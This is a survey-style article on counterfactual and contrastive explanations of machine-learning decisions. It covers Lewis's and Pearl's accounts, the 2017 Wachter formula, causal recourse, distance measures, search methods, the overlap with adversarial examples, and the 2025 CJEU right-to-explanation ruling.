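# Causal and feature-based counterfactual explanations of machine-learning decisions, and the search for the smallest contrast

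## What counterfactual and contrastive explanations are

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model's decision states what would have had to be different for the model to return another decision. The model is a function, fitted to past cases by a computer, that takes a list of features describing a new case, such as an applicant's income, age and debts, and returns a verdict or a score. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use these models in decisions about individuals, and the larger ones contain so many interacting quantities that a layperson is unlikely to be able to follow the calculation. Counterfactual explanations describe only how the result depends on the features, so the reader doesn't need to follow it.

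The standard example is a refused loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe an applicant who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) describe a 28-year-old software engineer who is refused a mortgage and asks the bank why it refused her and what she can do to get the loan in future. Because the two questions sound so similar, several research groups have derived the answer to the second directly from the answer to the first, which works only under assumptions that often fail.

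Her "why" also implies a contrast. She wants to know why the bank refused her rather than accepted her. Why it refused her rather than passing her file to a human officer is a different question with a different answer. The foil is the outcome that did not occur, with which she contrasts the actual one, and an explanation that addresses the contrast is a contrastive explanation. Peter Lipton in philosophy and Tim Miller in computer science have both built accounts of explanation around such contrasts. If a model can only accept or refuse, the foil is the other output. If it has more outputs, such as several interest rates, someone has to choose the foil before there is a definite question to answer. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, add that answers to why-questions should be selective. A printout of every feature and its value would be complete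 but would not help the applicant understand the refusal.

### Closest possible worlds

The engineer would presumably have got her mortgage with ten times the income, no debts and a different career, but telling her so would hardly help her. The idea that a counterfactual should depart from the facts as little as possible comes from the philosophy of language, chiefly from David Lewis. His 1973 book *Counterfactuals* opens with the claim that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. Lewis took this to mean that they topple over in any possible state of affairs where they have no tails and that resembles the actual one as much as their having no tails permits (Arregui, *Counterfactuals*, 2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) lists Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory as closely related and quotes William Todd's 1964 statement of the idea.

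In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things might have been. Roughly, a counterfactual "if A, then C" is true when, of all the worlds where A holds, C holds in the ones closest to ours. Lewis works through several difficulties with this formula in an essay from the same year, reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, and most of them also arise in machine learning.

No single fact about the world can change while all the others stay the same. If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, his ambitions, his soldiers' orders that day or the sound of oars in the water might also have had to be different. Lewis argues that no possible world keeps everything else fixed, so the most we can ask for is a world without gratuitous differences. A model's input, however, is a row of values, and a program can overwrite one of them without changing the others. The model will produce a decision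 for the new row even if it describes a person who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years of employment.

Ties are another difficulty. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and neither world is clearly closer to the actual one. Lewis allows several closest worlds, whereas Stalnaker had assumed one. Similarly, a higher income and a smaller debt may be equally small departures from an applicant's record. Sometimes there is no closest world. Among the worlds where Lewis is over seven feet tall, for any height he might have, there is another that exceeds seven feet by half as much. The same problem arises if a lender accepts every income strictly above £40,000, because for any accepted income there is a lower one that is also accepted. In practice, incomes are counted in whole pennies, so the lowest accepted income is £40,000.01.

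The harder remaining problem is that closeness depends on which similarities matter and how much. Lewis left this to conversational context, but the designer of a computer program must specify a distance measure. Wachter and colleagues adopted the phrase "closest possible world" but declined to prescribe one measure for every case. They thought several diverse explanations from nearby worlds would often inform people better than the single closest one.

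### Changing a feature alone, and changing it with its effects

The factual instance is the input the model actually received. A feature-based counterfactual is a changed input that yields a different decision, found by altering some features and keeping the rest at their actual values. Wachter and colleagues include keeping the other features fixed in their definition of a counterfactual explanation. In practice, this means anyone who can run the model on the changed input can check the claim, without knowing how features such as income, savings and debt affect one another in the real world.

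A causal counterfactual does require that knowledge. It is the state that would result if some features took new values and their effects on other features followed. The usual tool for working it out is a structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define by four ingredients:

- observed variables, such as the features in a loan application;
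- background terms, which stand for whatever influences those variables from outside the model;
- one function for each observed variable, giving its value from its direct causes and its background term;
- a probability distribution over the background terms.

The functions run in one direction. If income determines savings, changing income changes savings, but a gift added to savings does not raise income.

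An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding the equation that normally determines it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain how this differs from observation using a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. A farmer can infer something about the time of year from seeing the sprinkler running, but not from turning it on by hand, because the season then no longer determines whether it runs.

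*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step method for computing what would have happened. Suppose a feature B depends on a feature A by the rule B := 2A + U, where U is the background term, and a particular person has A = 1 and B = 3. The method can compute what B would have been for that person if A had been 2.

1. Infer the background term from the facts (Pearl's name for this step is abduction). Since 3 = 2 × 1 + U, this person's U is 1.
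2. Apply the intervention (action). Whatever normally determines A gives way to A = 2, and the equation for B stays.
3. Compute the consequences (prediction). B = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The causal counterfactual is therefore A = 2, B = 5. The feature-based version changes A to 2 and leaves B at 3. Under the equation, that pair requires U = −1, so it describes someone with a different background from the person who asked. In this example, the facts fix U exactly. When they don't, the first step gives a probability distribution over U, which leads to a distribution over B.

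Pearl presents the procedure as a replacement for Lewis's comparison of worlds. The minimal change removes only the altered variable's equation from the model, however large the consequences. This answers an old objection to similarity, raised by the philosopher Kit Fine. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he pressed it and someone had disconnected the switch looks far more like ours than one where the war happened. Pearl replies that pressing the button does not require a disconnected switch, so that scenario contains an unnecessary change. His account thus shifts the meaning of "small" from a small difference between outcomes to a small interference with mechanisms.

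The same example shows how Pearl's three levels of question differ, if we assume that U averages zero across the population and is independent of A.

- At the level of observation, one asks what seeing one thing implies about another: people who happen to have A = 2 have B = 4 on average.
- At the level of intervention, one asks what an action would bring about: if somebody set A to 2 for everyone, B would again average 4.
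- At the level of counterfactuals, one asks what would have happened in a case whose actual course is already known: for the person with A = 1 and B = 3, B would have been 5.

Observing A = 2 and setting A to 2 give the same result here only because A and B have no common cause. If a hidden cause raised both, data from people who happened to have A = 2 would not reliably show the effect of setting A to 2.

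Answering questions at the higher levels requires more knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave questions at higher levels undetermined, however much data there is. Even a controlled experiment does not settle questions at the top level. Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains that nobody can go back and watch patients who were given a drug as they would have been without it. Researchers have to fill the gap with assumptions about the equations, many of which no one can test. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, describes a trade-off in which more powerful causal tools apply to fewer situations.

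Ignoring the causal links can also make a sufficient change look insufficient. Suppose a bank accepts anyone for whom A + B is at least 7, and refuses a person with A = 1 and B = 3, who scores 4. On the feature-based reading, raising A to 2 gives a score of only 5. In the causal model, B rises to 5 as well, and the score is exactly 7. Ignoring the links can also make an insufficient change look sufficient. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) considers a lender that requires income to exceed expenditure by 1 unit, and an applicant with income 1 and expenditure 0.5. If the two features move independently, a raise of 0.5 is enough. But people who earn more tend to spend more. If each extra unit of income brings α units of extra spending, an applicant who gets a raise of 0.5 will be refused again. The necessary raise is 0.5/(1 − α), which is twice the original figure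 when α = 0.5, and no raise is enough when α is 1 or more.

### Three meanings of "smallest"

Writers on the subject all look for the smallest change, but they define "smallest" differently. Some mean the input closest to the factual instance among those that yield the other decision. Others mean the fewest changed features, and prefer a large change to one feature over small changes to five. Still others mean the action that takes the person the least effort, counting the changes it causes in other features. In the example of the invented bank, each definition leads to a different answer.

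| Meaning of "smallest" | Change | Resulting A and B | Straight-line distance from the factual instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest input | raise A and B by 1.5 each | 2.5 and 4.5 | 2.12 |
| Fewest features | raise A by 3, hold B | 4 and 3 | 3.00 |
| Cheapest action | raise A by 1, let B follow | 2 and 5 | 2.24 |

Cost here means the size of the change that the person makes herself. On that count the last row is much the cheapest, at 1 unit, though it does not lead to the nearest accepted input. (Raising B by 3 and holding A would do equally well in the middle row, so ties turn up even here.)

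Distance and effort also differ in other ways. Karimi and colleagues point out that distance is normally symmetric, while effort is not. The gap between two bank balances is the same in both directions, but spending 500 dollars is easier than saving it. Steps of equal size can also take different amounts of effort, such as moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile in school grades and moving from the 90th to the 95th. Some features, like a credit score, can't be changed directly but improve when the person pays off debts regularly, so a search that treats the score as fixed will miss that route. Karimi and colleagues argue that someone who wants the decision changed should get the effective action that takes the least effort, even if the resulting profile is not the nearest one. They concede that most researchers compute the nearest input instead, because finding that action requires a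 causal model that is seldom available.

### What the explanation is for

The appropriate meaning depends on what the person wants to do with the answer. Wachter and colleagues name three aims: to understand why the decision came out as it did, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result later.

A feature-based counterfactual is arguably enough for understanding a decision, because the model's output depends only on its inputs. To contest a decision, a person needs a counterfactual that exposes something wrong, whether or not they could make the change it describes. If the bank recorded an income of £30,000 by mistake, the applicant needs to know that the correct figure would have changed the decision. Karimi and colleagues imagine a doctoral student from the Middle East whom the United States refuses a visa to attend a conference, when similar students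 born elsewhere receive one. He cannot change his birthplace, so the explanation is useless as advice, but it gives him strong grounds for a complaint.

Reversing a decision is the most demanding of these aims. Recourse here means actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. The actions must be possible for that person, their side effects matter, and the decision rule must be the same when she applies again. Beretta criticises standard formulations for leaving out time, since the time a plan needs to take effect can affect whether it is feasible and how burdensome it is.

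### How researchers measure quality

Four measures recur in the experimental literature. Validity means that the proposed change produces the other decision. Proximity is how small the total change is under a stated distance measure, sparsity is how few features change, and plausibility is how well the changed input resembles cases that really occur. The benchmark *RecourseBench* (2026) measures validity as the share of cases in which a method finds an input with the desired outcome, proximity as the average straight-line distance to that input, sparsity as the average number of changed features, and plausibility as the average distance from the new input to its nearest neighbours in the training data. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) instead measures proximity by Gower distance, which puts numerical and categorical features on a common scale. For plausibility it uses a neural network trained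 to restore corrupted records, on the reasoning that the network will restore a record badly if it is unlike the training data. Proximity or plausibility scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

Validity also depends on the kind of counterfactual, though it seems the least debatable of the four. To test a feature-based change, a researcher feeds the altered input to the model and checks the output. Plečko and colleagues' applicant, with her raise of 0.5, would pass this test because it holds her spending constant.

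The measures can also conflict. The nearest input with a different outcome may combine values that hardly any real person has, and a search for more ordinary cases has to move farther from the original input. Changing only one feature increases the distance, as the table shows. Restricting the search to features a person can actually change may leave no counterfactual. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes this conflict between actionability and the requirement that an explainer always return an answer. The usual argument for changing fewer features is that people understand and carry out short lists more easily, but Karimi and colleagues report that not everyone agrees that fewer changes make a better explanation.

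## Finding the nearest changed input: the 2017 proposal and its reception in European law

Most programs that compute feature-based counterfactuals are based on a formula that Wachter and colleagues published in 2017. Their motive was legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect, and lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of decisions a computer made about them. Wachter and colleagues thought it did not, because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is in the non-binding preamble. Even a binding right would have covered few cases, because the relevant articles apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects.

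Wachter and colleagues saw two further obstacles to explaining how a model works. Models are complex, and companies have reasons to keep their workings private. The workings may be a trade secret or reveal other people's data, and applicants who know them may game the system. A counterfactual can explain a decision without disclosing them. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed that organisations give counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable automated decisions, even where the GDPR's conditions do not apply.

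Wachter and colleagues' template for a counterfactual explanation names the model's score, the input values that led to it, and other values that would have led to a different score. They took this form from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers ask whether a person would still believe something if it were false. In one of their examples, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. They would not trust that person under another star sign, so the star sign explains the belief, even though it has no bearing on honesty. Likewise, a counterfactual about a model's output can be true even if the model is wrong about the world.

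### Trading the target against the distance

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the known results of past cases. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, until the output reaches a chosen target. The input x′ they are looking for makes this sum as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the factual instance, f the model, y′ the target score and d the distance measure. The first term penalises a score that misses the target, the second penalises distance from x, and λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The program minimises the sum for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

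Suppose a lender scores applications as x₁ + 2x₂ and approves those that score at least 10. An applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 scores 8. If d adds up the sizes of the changes, raising x₂ is best, because each unit adds two points. With λ = 1, the loss is smallest at x₂ = 3.875, where the score is 9.75 and the lender still refuses. With λ = 10, the score is 9.975. The score stays below 10 for any finite λ, so a programmer has to aim slightly above the threshold and run the model on the result to check that the decision changes.

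### How the distance measure decides the answer

Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that accounts for how much each feature varies. They measure this variation by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median gap between each person's value and the median value in the data. A few extreme values hardly affect it. The distance is the sum, over all features, of the size of the change divided by that feature's MAD, so a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies widely.

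The 2017 proposal measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes (the L1 distance) rather than their squares, because this tends to leave most features unchanged. Squaring makes very small changes count for almost nothing, so the smallest total usually comes from spreading the change over every feature.

For the applicant at (2, 3), three reasonable distance measures each give a different nearest accepted input. The table shows her distance from three accepted inputs under unweighted L1, straight-line distance (L2), and L1 weighted for a spread of 1 in x₁ and 0.25 in x₂.

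| Accepted input | Plain L1 | L2 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| (2.4, 3.8) | 1.20 | 0.89 | 3.60 |
| (4, 3) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

For the same model, plain L1 selects (2, 4), L2 selects (2.4, 3.8) and weighted L1 selects (4, 3). Weighted L1 changes x₁ whenever its spread is more than twice that of x₂. A bank could therefore change its explanations by computing the spreads from its existing customers instead of from all applicants. The weighting usually fails for yes-or-no features, because the MAD is zero when more than half the people share a value, and someone then has to choose another weight.

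Wachter and colleagues show the same dependence on real data. They trained a small neural network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law-school admission test (LSAT) score. They then asked, for five students, what would have produced a predicted score of 0, the average.

The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but with plain squared differences the search returned values such as 0.9 and −1.0. The researchers solved this by running the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the nearer result. However, for one student with a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, the nearest counterfactual then had a GPA of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and an LSAT score of 20.6. The distance counted a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in LSAT score, although GPAs vary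 far less. When the researchers divided each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation, the counterfactual had a GPA of 2.9 and an LSAT score of 34.1. The MAD-weighted L1 distance left the GPA at 2.7 and put the LSAT score at 34.9.

Two of the five students already had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe how to get a lower one. One of them had a test score of 39.0 and would have had an average prediction with 34.0. This happens because the formula penalizes any difference from the target prediction, even when the student's prediction is higher.

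The counterfactuals for both black students change their race to white, but those for the three white students leave race unchanged, even though the same network made all five predictions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute is evidence that the decision depends on that attribute, but one that leaves it unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

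Their other experiment used medical records of women of Pima heritage. A similar network computed a diabetes risk between 0 and 1 from eight variables, and the program looked for changes that would have made the risk 0.5, keeping every variable within the range found in the data. One woman would have scored 0.51 with a two-hour insulin level of 154.3, and another with a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. The answers are short, as intended, but they treat glucose and insulin as if either could change without the other. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification on the grounds that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, and mistakes in different entries may well be independent. They also doubt that a company could build an accurate causal model of pregnancies, age and body mass index, let alone explain it to a layperson, though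 they concede that doctors choosing a treatment might want one.

### What the search methods guarantee

Wachter and colleagues search by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. At each step, the program calculates how a slight change in each feature would affect the sum, then adjusts all the features slightly to lower it. This requires a model whose score changes smoothly, which rules out decision trees. The search can also end at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. The researchers therefore start from several random inputs, keep the best result and suggest offering the others as alternative explanations. The result is still not guaranteed to be the nearest counterfactual, and a failed search does not prove that none exists.

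That last limitation is serious for someone who wants to know whether any action would get them the loan. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, removed it for models that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They list the values that each feature may take for a particular person. Age cannot change, for example, and a doctorate can be gained but not lost. They then give the list to an integer-programming solver, which finds the best combination of discrete choices under linear constraints. In their experiments, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds to return either the easiest allowed change or a proof that no allowed change would reverse the decision. If the applicant at (2, 3) cannot change x₁ and cannot raise x₂ above 3.5, her best possible score is 9, and the solver would report that she has no way to get the loan.

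Ustun and colleagues also show how an accurate model can leave some people with no way to be accepted. Suppose only people who answer yes to every question on a list are likely to repay, and the model accepts exactly those people. Anyone who answers no to a question about something they cannot change can never be accepted. A linear model leaves nobody in this position if every feature it uses can be changed and it does not give everyone the same verdict. A proof that everyone has recourse depends on the limits that someone sets for each feature. With no upper limit on income, for instance, a person may count as having recourse even if the model requires their income to rise from $50,000 to $1 million.

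*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) extended guarantees to decision trees, random forests (collections of trees that vote) and neural networks. Its method, MACE, translates the model into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any input within a given distance gets the other decision. MACE halves the distance until the solver proves that no such input is that close, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest distance that failed and the smallest that succeeded. In the lender's example under plain L1, it might find an accepted input within distances 2 and 1 but none within 0.5 or 0.75, so the nearest lies between 0.75 and 1. Each further check halves this range. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten checks determine the distance to the nearest input to within a thousandth.

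The researchers tested MACE on 500 rejected cases from each of three datasets, Adult (census records), Credit (loan defaults) and COMPAS (bail decisions). It always found an answer, and its answers were closer than those of competing methods by an average of 70.2% on Adult, 75.4% on Credit and 21.1% on COMPAS. On Credit, its answers were about 40% closer under L1 than the integer program's, probably because that program considers only values on its grid. But the neural networks had only two hidden layers of ten units each, and the running time depends on the solver, so these results don't show that the method would work on a large model.

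The same experiments show how much the choice of distance measure matters. For a random forest trained on Adult, the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 13.2% of cases when distance was the number of changed features, in 20.4% when it was the average size of the changes, and in 84.4% when it was the largest single change. Under the last measure, changes smaller than the largest do not add to the distance, so many of those changes of age may have been unnecessary. In many cases the person would have had to become younger. When the researchers ruled out changes of age, the distance based on average size roughly doubled for the people affected.

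In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue that the nearest input is often the wrong target, because it may resemble no real case and there may be no gradual way to reach it. Their program connects each record in the training data to similar records and gives each connection a weight, which rises with its length and falls with the density of the data around its midpoint. In their experiments they used the negative logarithm of the density, so a step through a region of density 0.05 has over four times the weight of an equally long step at density 0.5. A standard route-finding algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight from the applicant to a record that the model accepts with enough confidence.

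The endpoint is therefore a real case, and the path to it has the lowest total weight in the network of records. However, that case may not be nearby, and the method may not find one at all. In their tests with invented data, strict settings produced no counterfactual and very loose settings produced a bad one. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a common implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of records, so the paper uses only a sample of the data. A more basic weakness is that the records usually describe different people at a single point in time. A dense path shows that there are people at every stage along it, but perhaps none of them ever moved from one stage to the next.

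Later work combines these aims more often than it replaces them. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) develops the idea of dense paths further, and *P²CE* (2026) starts from the 2017 formula but looks for plausible counterfactuals that no other candidate beats on every goal at once. (Readers who compare the papers should know that Poyiadzi and colleagues print the formula with λ in front of the distance. In that version λ has to fall, not rise, for the score to approach its target.)

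### Why a nearest input can resemble an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, often so slightly that people do not notice. In a well-known example, an image classifier labels a turtle a rifle. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that programs for producing such examples solve nearly the same problem as their own method. One of these programs, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name".

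In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) showed that if the score is linear near the input, the 2017 search and two well-known attacks, including DeepFool, return the same changed input at suitable settings. In the lender's example, the applicant lacks 2 points, and the weights in the score are 1 and 2. DeepFool divides the 2 missing points by the sum of the squared weights, 1² + 2² = 5, to get 0.4, then increases each feature by 0.4 times its weight. This gives (2.4, 3.8), the same input that L2 distance selected above.

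With two features, the change is easy to see and understand, but an image has thousands of features. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the favourable direction adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 point to the score, though nobody would notice the difference in any one pixel. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how a search for an explanation of an image can instead produce an attack of this kind, because the altered image satisfies both validity and proximity. Researchers disagree about why models are vulnerable to these attacks. Some blame the models' near-linear behaviour, while others have found that models rely on fragile patterns that are useful for prediction but that people don't use.

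Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that an adversarial example has to make the model wrong, whereas a counterfactual may be a case that the model classifies correctly. A counterfactual should also be as close as possible to the original input, while an attacker can use any input that is close enough for the purpose. He imagines a loan applicant who learns that she would have been successful with a salary €5,000 higher and one loan fewer. She could also get the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, because the form asks about pets and the bank is unlikely to check. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard generating counterfactuals and generating adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They find the difference in what the changes mean to people, since an applicant can make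 sense of a change in salary but not of a pattern of faint dots.

Both accounts imply that the formula alone is not enough to distinguish an explanation from an attack. Requiring realistic inputs does not fully distinguish them either. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that a method for finding realistic counterfactuals and a method for finding natural-looking adversarial examples have the same objective if both use the same generator of realistic data and every feature is allowed to change.

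A counterfactual that looks like an adversarial example can still describe the model correctly. If two more pets really would have secured the loan, the applicant has discovered a serious flaw in the bank's model. Some researchers therefore try to fix the model rather than the search for counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a method that generates counterfactuals during training and uses them to teach the model. In its experiments, the method reduced the implausibility of the counterfactuals by up to 90% and made the models more robust against adversarial examples.

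### Whether a changed input explains the decision

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, object to the 2017 proposal because even a realistic changed input gives only one point on the other side of the model's decision boundary and doesn't show the boundary's shape. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who is 45, has a degree and earns $32,000, and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. He still doesn't know whether the model ignores his salary until it reaches $35,000 or takes gradual account of it. Perhaps $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA.

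The objection rests on the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. Woodward holds that an explanation needs both a general relation between causes and effect that still holds when someone changes the causes, and particular cases that follow from it. White and d'Avila Garcez compare giving only a counterfactual to doing physics by listing cases without looking for the equations. Their program, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's behaviour around one person and checks it against actual counterfactuals. In one example, a network gives a person a 0.26 probability of earning over $50,000. If the person were married, the network would give 0.57, while the fitted equation predicts 0.61, and the user can see this error.

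White and d'Avila Garcez concede that such an equation may be too complicated for a bank customer. It is also only an approximation. Wachter and colleagues had already rejected local approximations as explanations for laypeople, because the approximations can be badly wrong for other inputs and can give very different estimates of a feature's importance even in simple cases. A single counterfactual conveys much less, but it is exactly true of the model.

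Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, answers a related doubt about whether these counterfactuals reveal causes at all. He distinguishes the world, where salary may affect savings, from the model, which receives salary and savings as separate inputs. Changing an input is an intervention on the model, even if nobody could make the same change in the world without side effects. On Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while the other variables in the chosen set stay fixed. A feature-based counterfactual that changes the decision by changing a single input meets this definition. If several inputs must change together to change the decision, Baron treats the group as a single variable and each member as part of a cause.

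The grouping would include unnecessary features if a counterfactual contained changes that weren't needed to alter the decision. The nearest input contains no such changes, provided that every change adds to the distance, because undoing an unnecessary change would give a closer input with the same decision. Gradient descent may stop before it finds the nearest input, which is one reason other researchers search for minimal sets of features directly.

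Baron concludes that the 2017 approach always gives some genuine causal information but cannot guarantee all of it. In the lender's example, an applicant given the nearest counterfactual under weighted L1 hears only about x₁, although x₂ counts double in the score and raising it by 1 would have been enough. Baron imagines a bank that exploits this deliberately. It uses race in its decisions but measures distance so that any change of race is farther than any change of income or debt. Its counterfactuals are all true but never mention race. The law-school results contain a milder, unintended version of the same omission.

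This answers only part of the objection from White and d'Avila Garcez. Mr Jones does learn a cause of his refusal from the counterfactual. But Woodward also asks for a general relation, as Baron himself notes, and a single changed input does not supply one. A person contesting a decision may also need to know every feature that made a difference, and a short list of nearest changes can mislead them by leaving some out.

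### The right to an explanation after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the legal premise of the 2017 proposal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract at €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her a poor risk. Yet Dun & Bradstreet Austria later sent her information showing that her credit standing was very good. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but refused to disclose more, claiming that the rest was a trade secret.

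An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK sued, and the Vienna administrative court had to determine what information the company had to give her. Its expert recommended disclosing the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much.

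The ruling went further than Wachter and colleagues had expected of the law in some respects and less far in others. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex its system, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The right still covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect a person significantly, a limit the 2017 paper had listed among its obstacles.

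Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes closest to the 2017 proposal. There the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in the data used would have led to a different result. In its press release, the Court said such information "could in particular be appropriate". This wording permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them. One nearest counterfactual might not be enough, because CK must be able to tell which of her data the company used, and a nearest counterfactual shows only the features that change. A cautious company would probably list the data and give the counterfactual as well.

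In response to the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers on 11 March 2025 to make firms aware of the right to information about credit scoring. A later judgment concerns the abuse of access requests in general. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*, the Court ruled on 19 March 2026 that a company may refuse a request, even a person's first, made only to obtain compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. The case involved a man known for signing up to newsletters, asking for his data and then claiming damages.

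The 2025 judgment does not settle which variation a company should describe, how it should measure distance, or whether other data should change along with the one it varies. Suppose a scoring company tells CK that a different address would have changed the result. If the company held her other data fixed, the statement shows her how it used her address, so she can challenge that use. It does not tell her what would happen if she moved, since her rent or her job might change too. The Court's reasoning arguably favours holding the other data fixed, because the Court describes the main purpose of the right as letting people express their view of a decision and contest it. But the Court did not discuss the difference, and the judgment does not require a company to say which kind of statement it is giving.

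## Salary and savings: when changing one feature changes another

Advice on how to reverse a decision has to account for how changing one feature can change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a bank loan to show how much this can matter, then replace the search for the nearest input with a search for the action that takes the least effort.

In the example, a bank adds an applicant's annual salary to five times her bank balance and grants the loan if the total is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000, which is $25,000 short. If only one feature changes, she needs either a salary of $100,000, a third more than she earns, or a balance of $30,000, a fifth more than she has. The balance needs to rise by only $5,000 because the bank multiplies it by five.

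Now suppose that people who want to buy a home save 30% of their salary, so that the causal model contains this equation:

balance := 0.3 × salary + U

For this applicant, U = 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. A one-dollar raise adds one dollar to her total directly and 30 cents to her balance, which the bank counts as $1.50. Each extra dollar of salary therefore adds $2.50 to her total, so a raise of 25,000/2.5 = $10,000 is enough. Her salary becomes $85,000, her balance $28,000 and her total 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000.

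The feature-based advice to earn $100,000 would also get her the loan, but the raise would be two and a half times as large as necessary. Her balance would rise to $32,500 and her total to $262,500. Beretta compares feature-based advice to walking straight to the nearest refuge, whatever the terrain, and causal advice to using a map to find the fastest route, which may lead to a different refuge.

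The savings equation treats a person's balance as a fixed share of one year's salary plus a constant, so it ignores how savings build up over time. Someone who saves 30% of a $75,000 salary puts away $22,500 a year and would have the missing $5,000 in under three months without a raise. The equation is good enough to show how a causal link changes the answer, but a bank could not use it to advise anyone.

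### Searching for actions instead of inputs

Reading the nearest accepted input as a list of things to do equates distance with effort. Karimi and colleagues point out that it also assumes that making those changes leads to that input. Their own formulation searches over actions. An action A sets one or more features to new values, and the program looks for the action with the lowest cost(A; x) that satisfies

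h(x′) ≠ h(x), where x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here x is the factual instance and h is the bank's decision. F is the set of causal equations that turn background terms into features. F⁻¹ inverts them to recover the person's background terms, and F_A is F with the action applied. The expression for x′ thus combines Pearl's three steps. The action must also be feasible for the person, and a designer can require x′ to be plausible. Karimi and colleagues call the solution recourse through minimal interventions. The cost of the action does not include the $3,000 that the applicant's balance gains from her raise.

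The calculation is easy in an additive-noise model, where each feature equals some function of its direct causes plus a background term. The new value of feature i is then

- xᵢ + δᵢ, if the person changes that feature by δᵢ;
- xᵢ + fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values of its causes), if she leaves it alone.

The background term is the same before and after the action, so it cancels. For example, the applicant's new balance is 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $28,000. A program can work through the features in causal order, even if the functions are not linear. Existing search methods can use the formula as an extra constraint. Karimi and colleagues added it to MACE, the solver-based method for finding nearest inputs.

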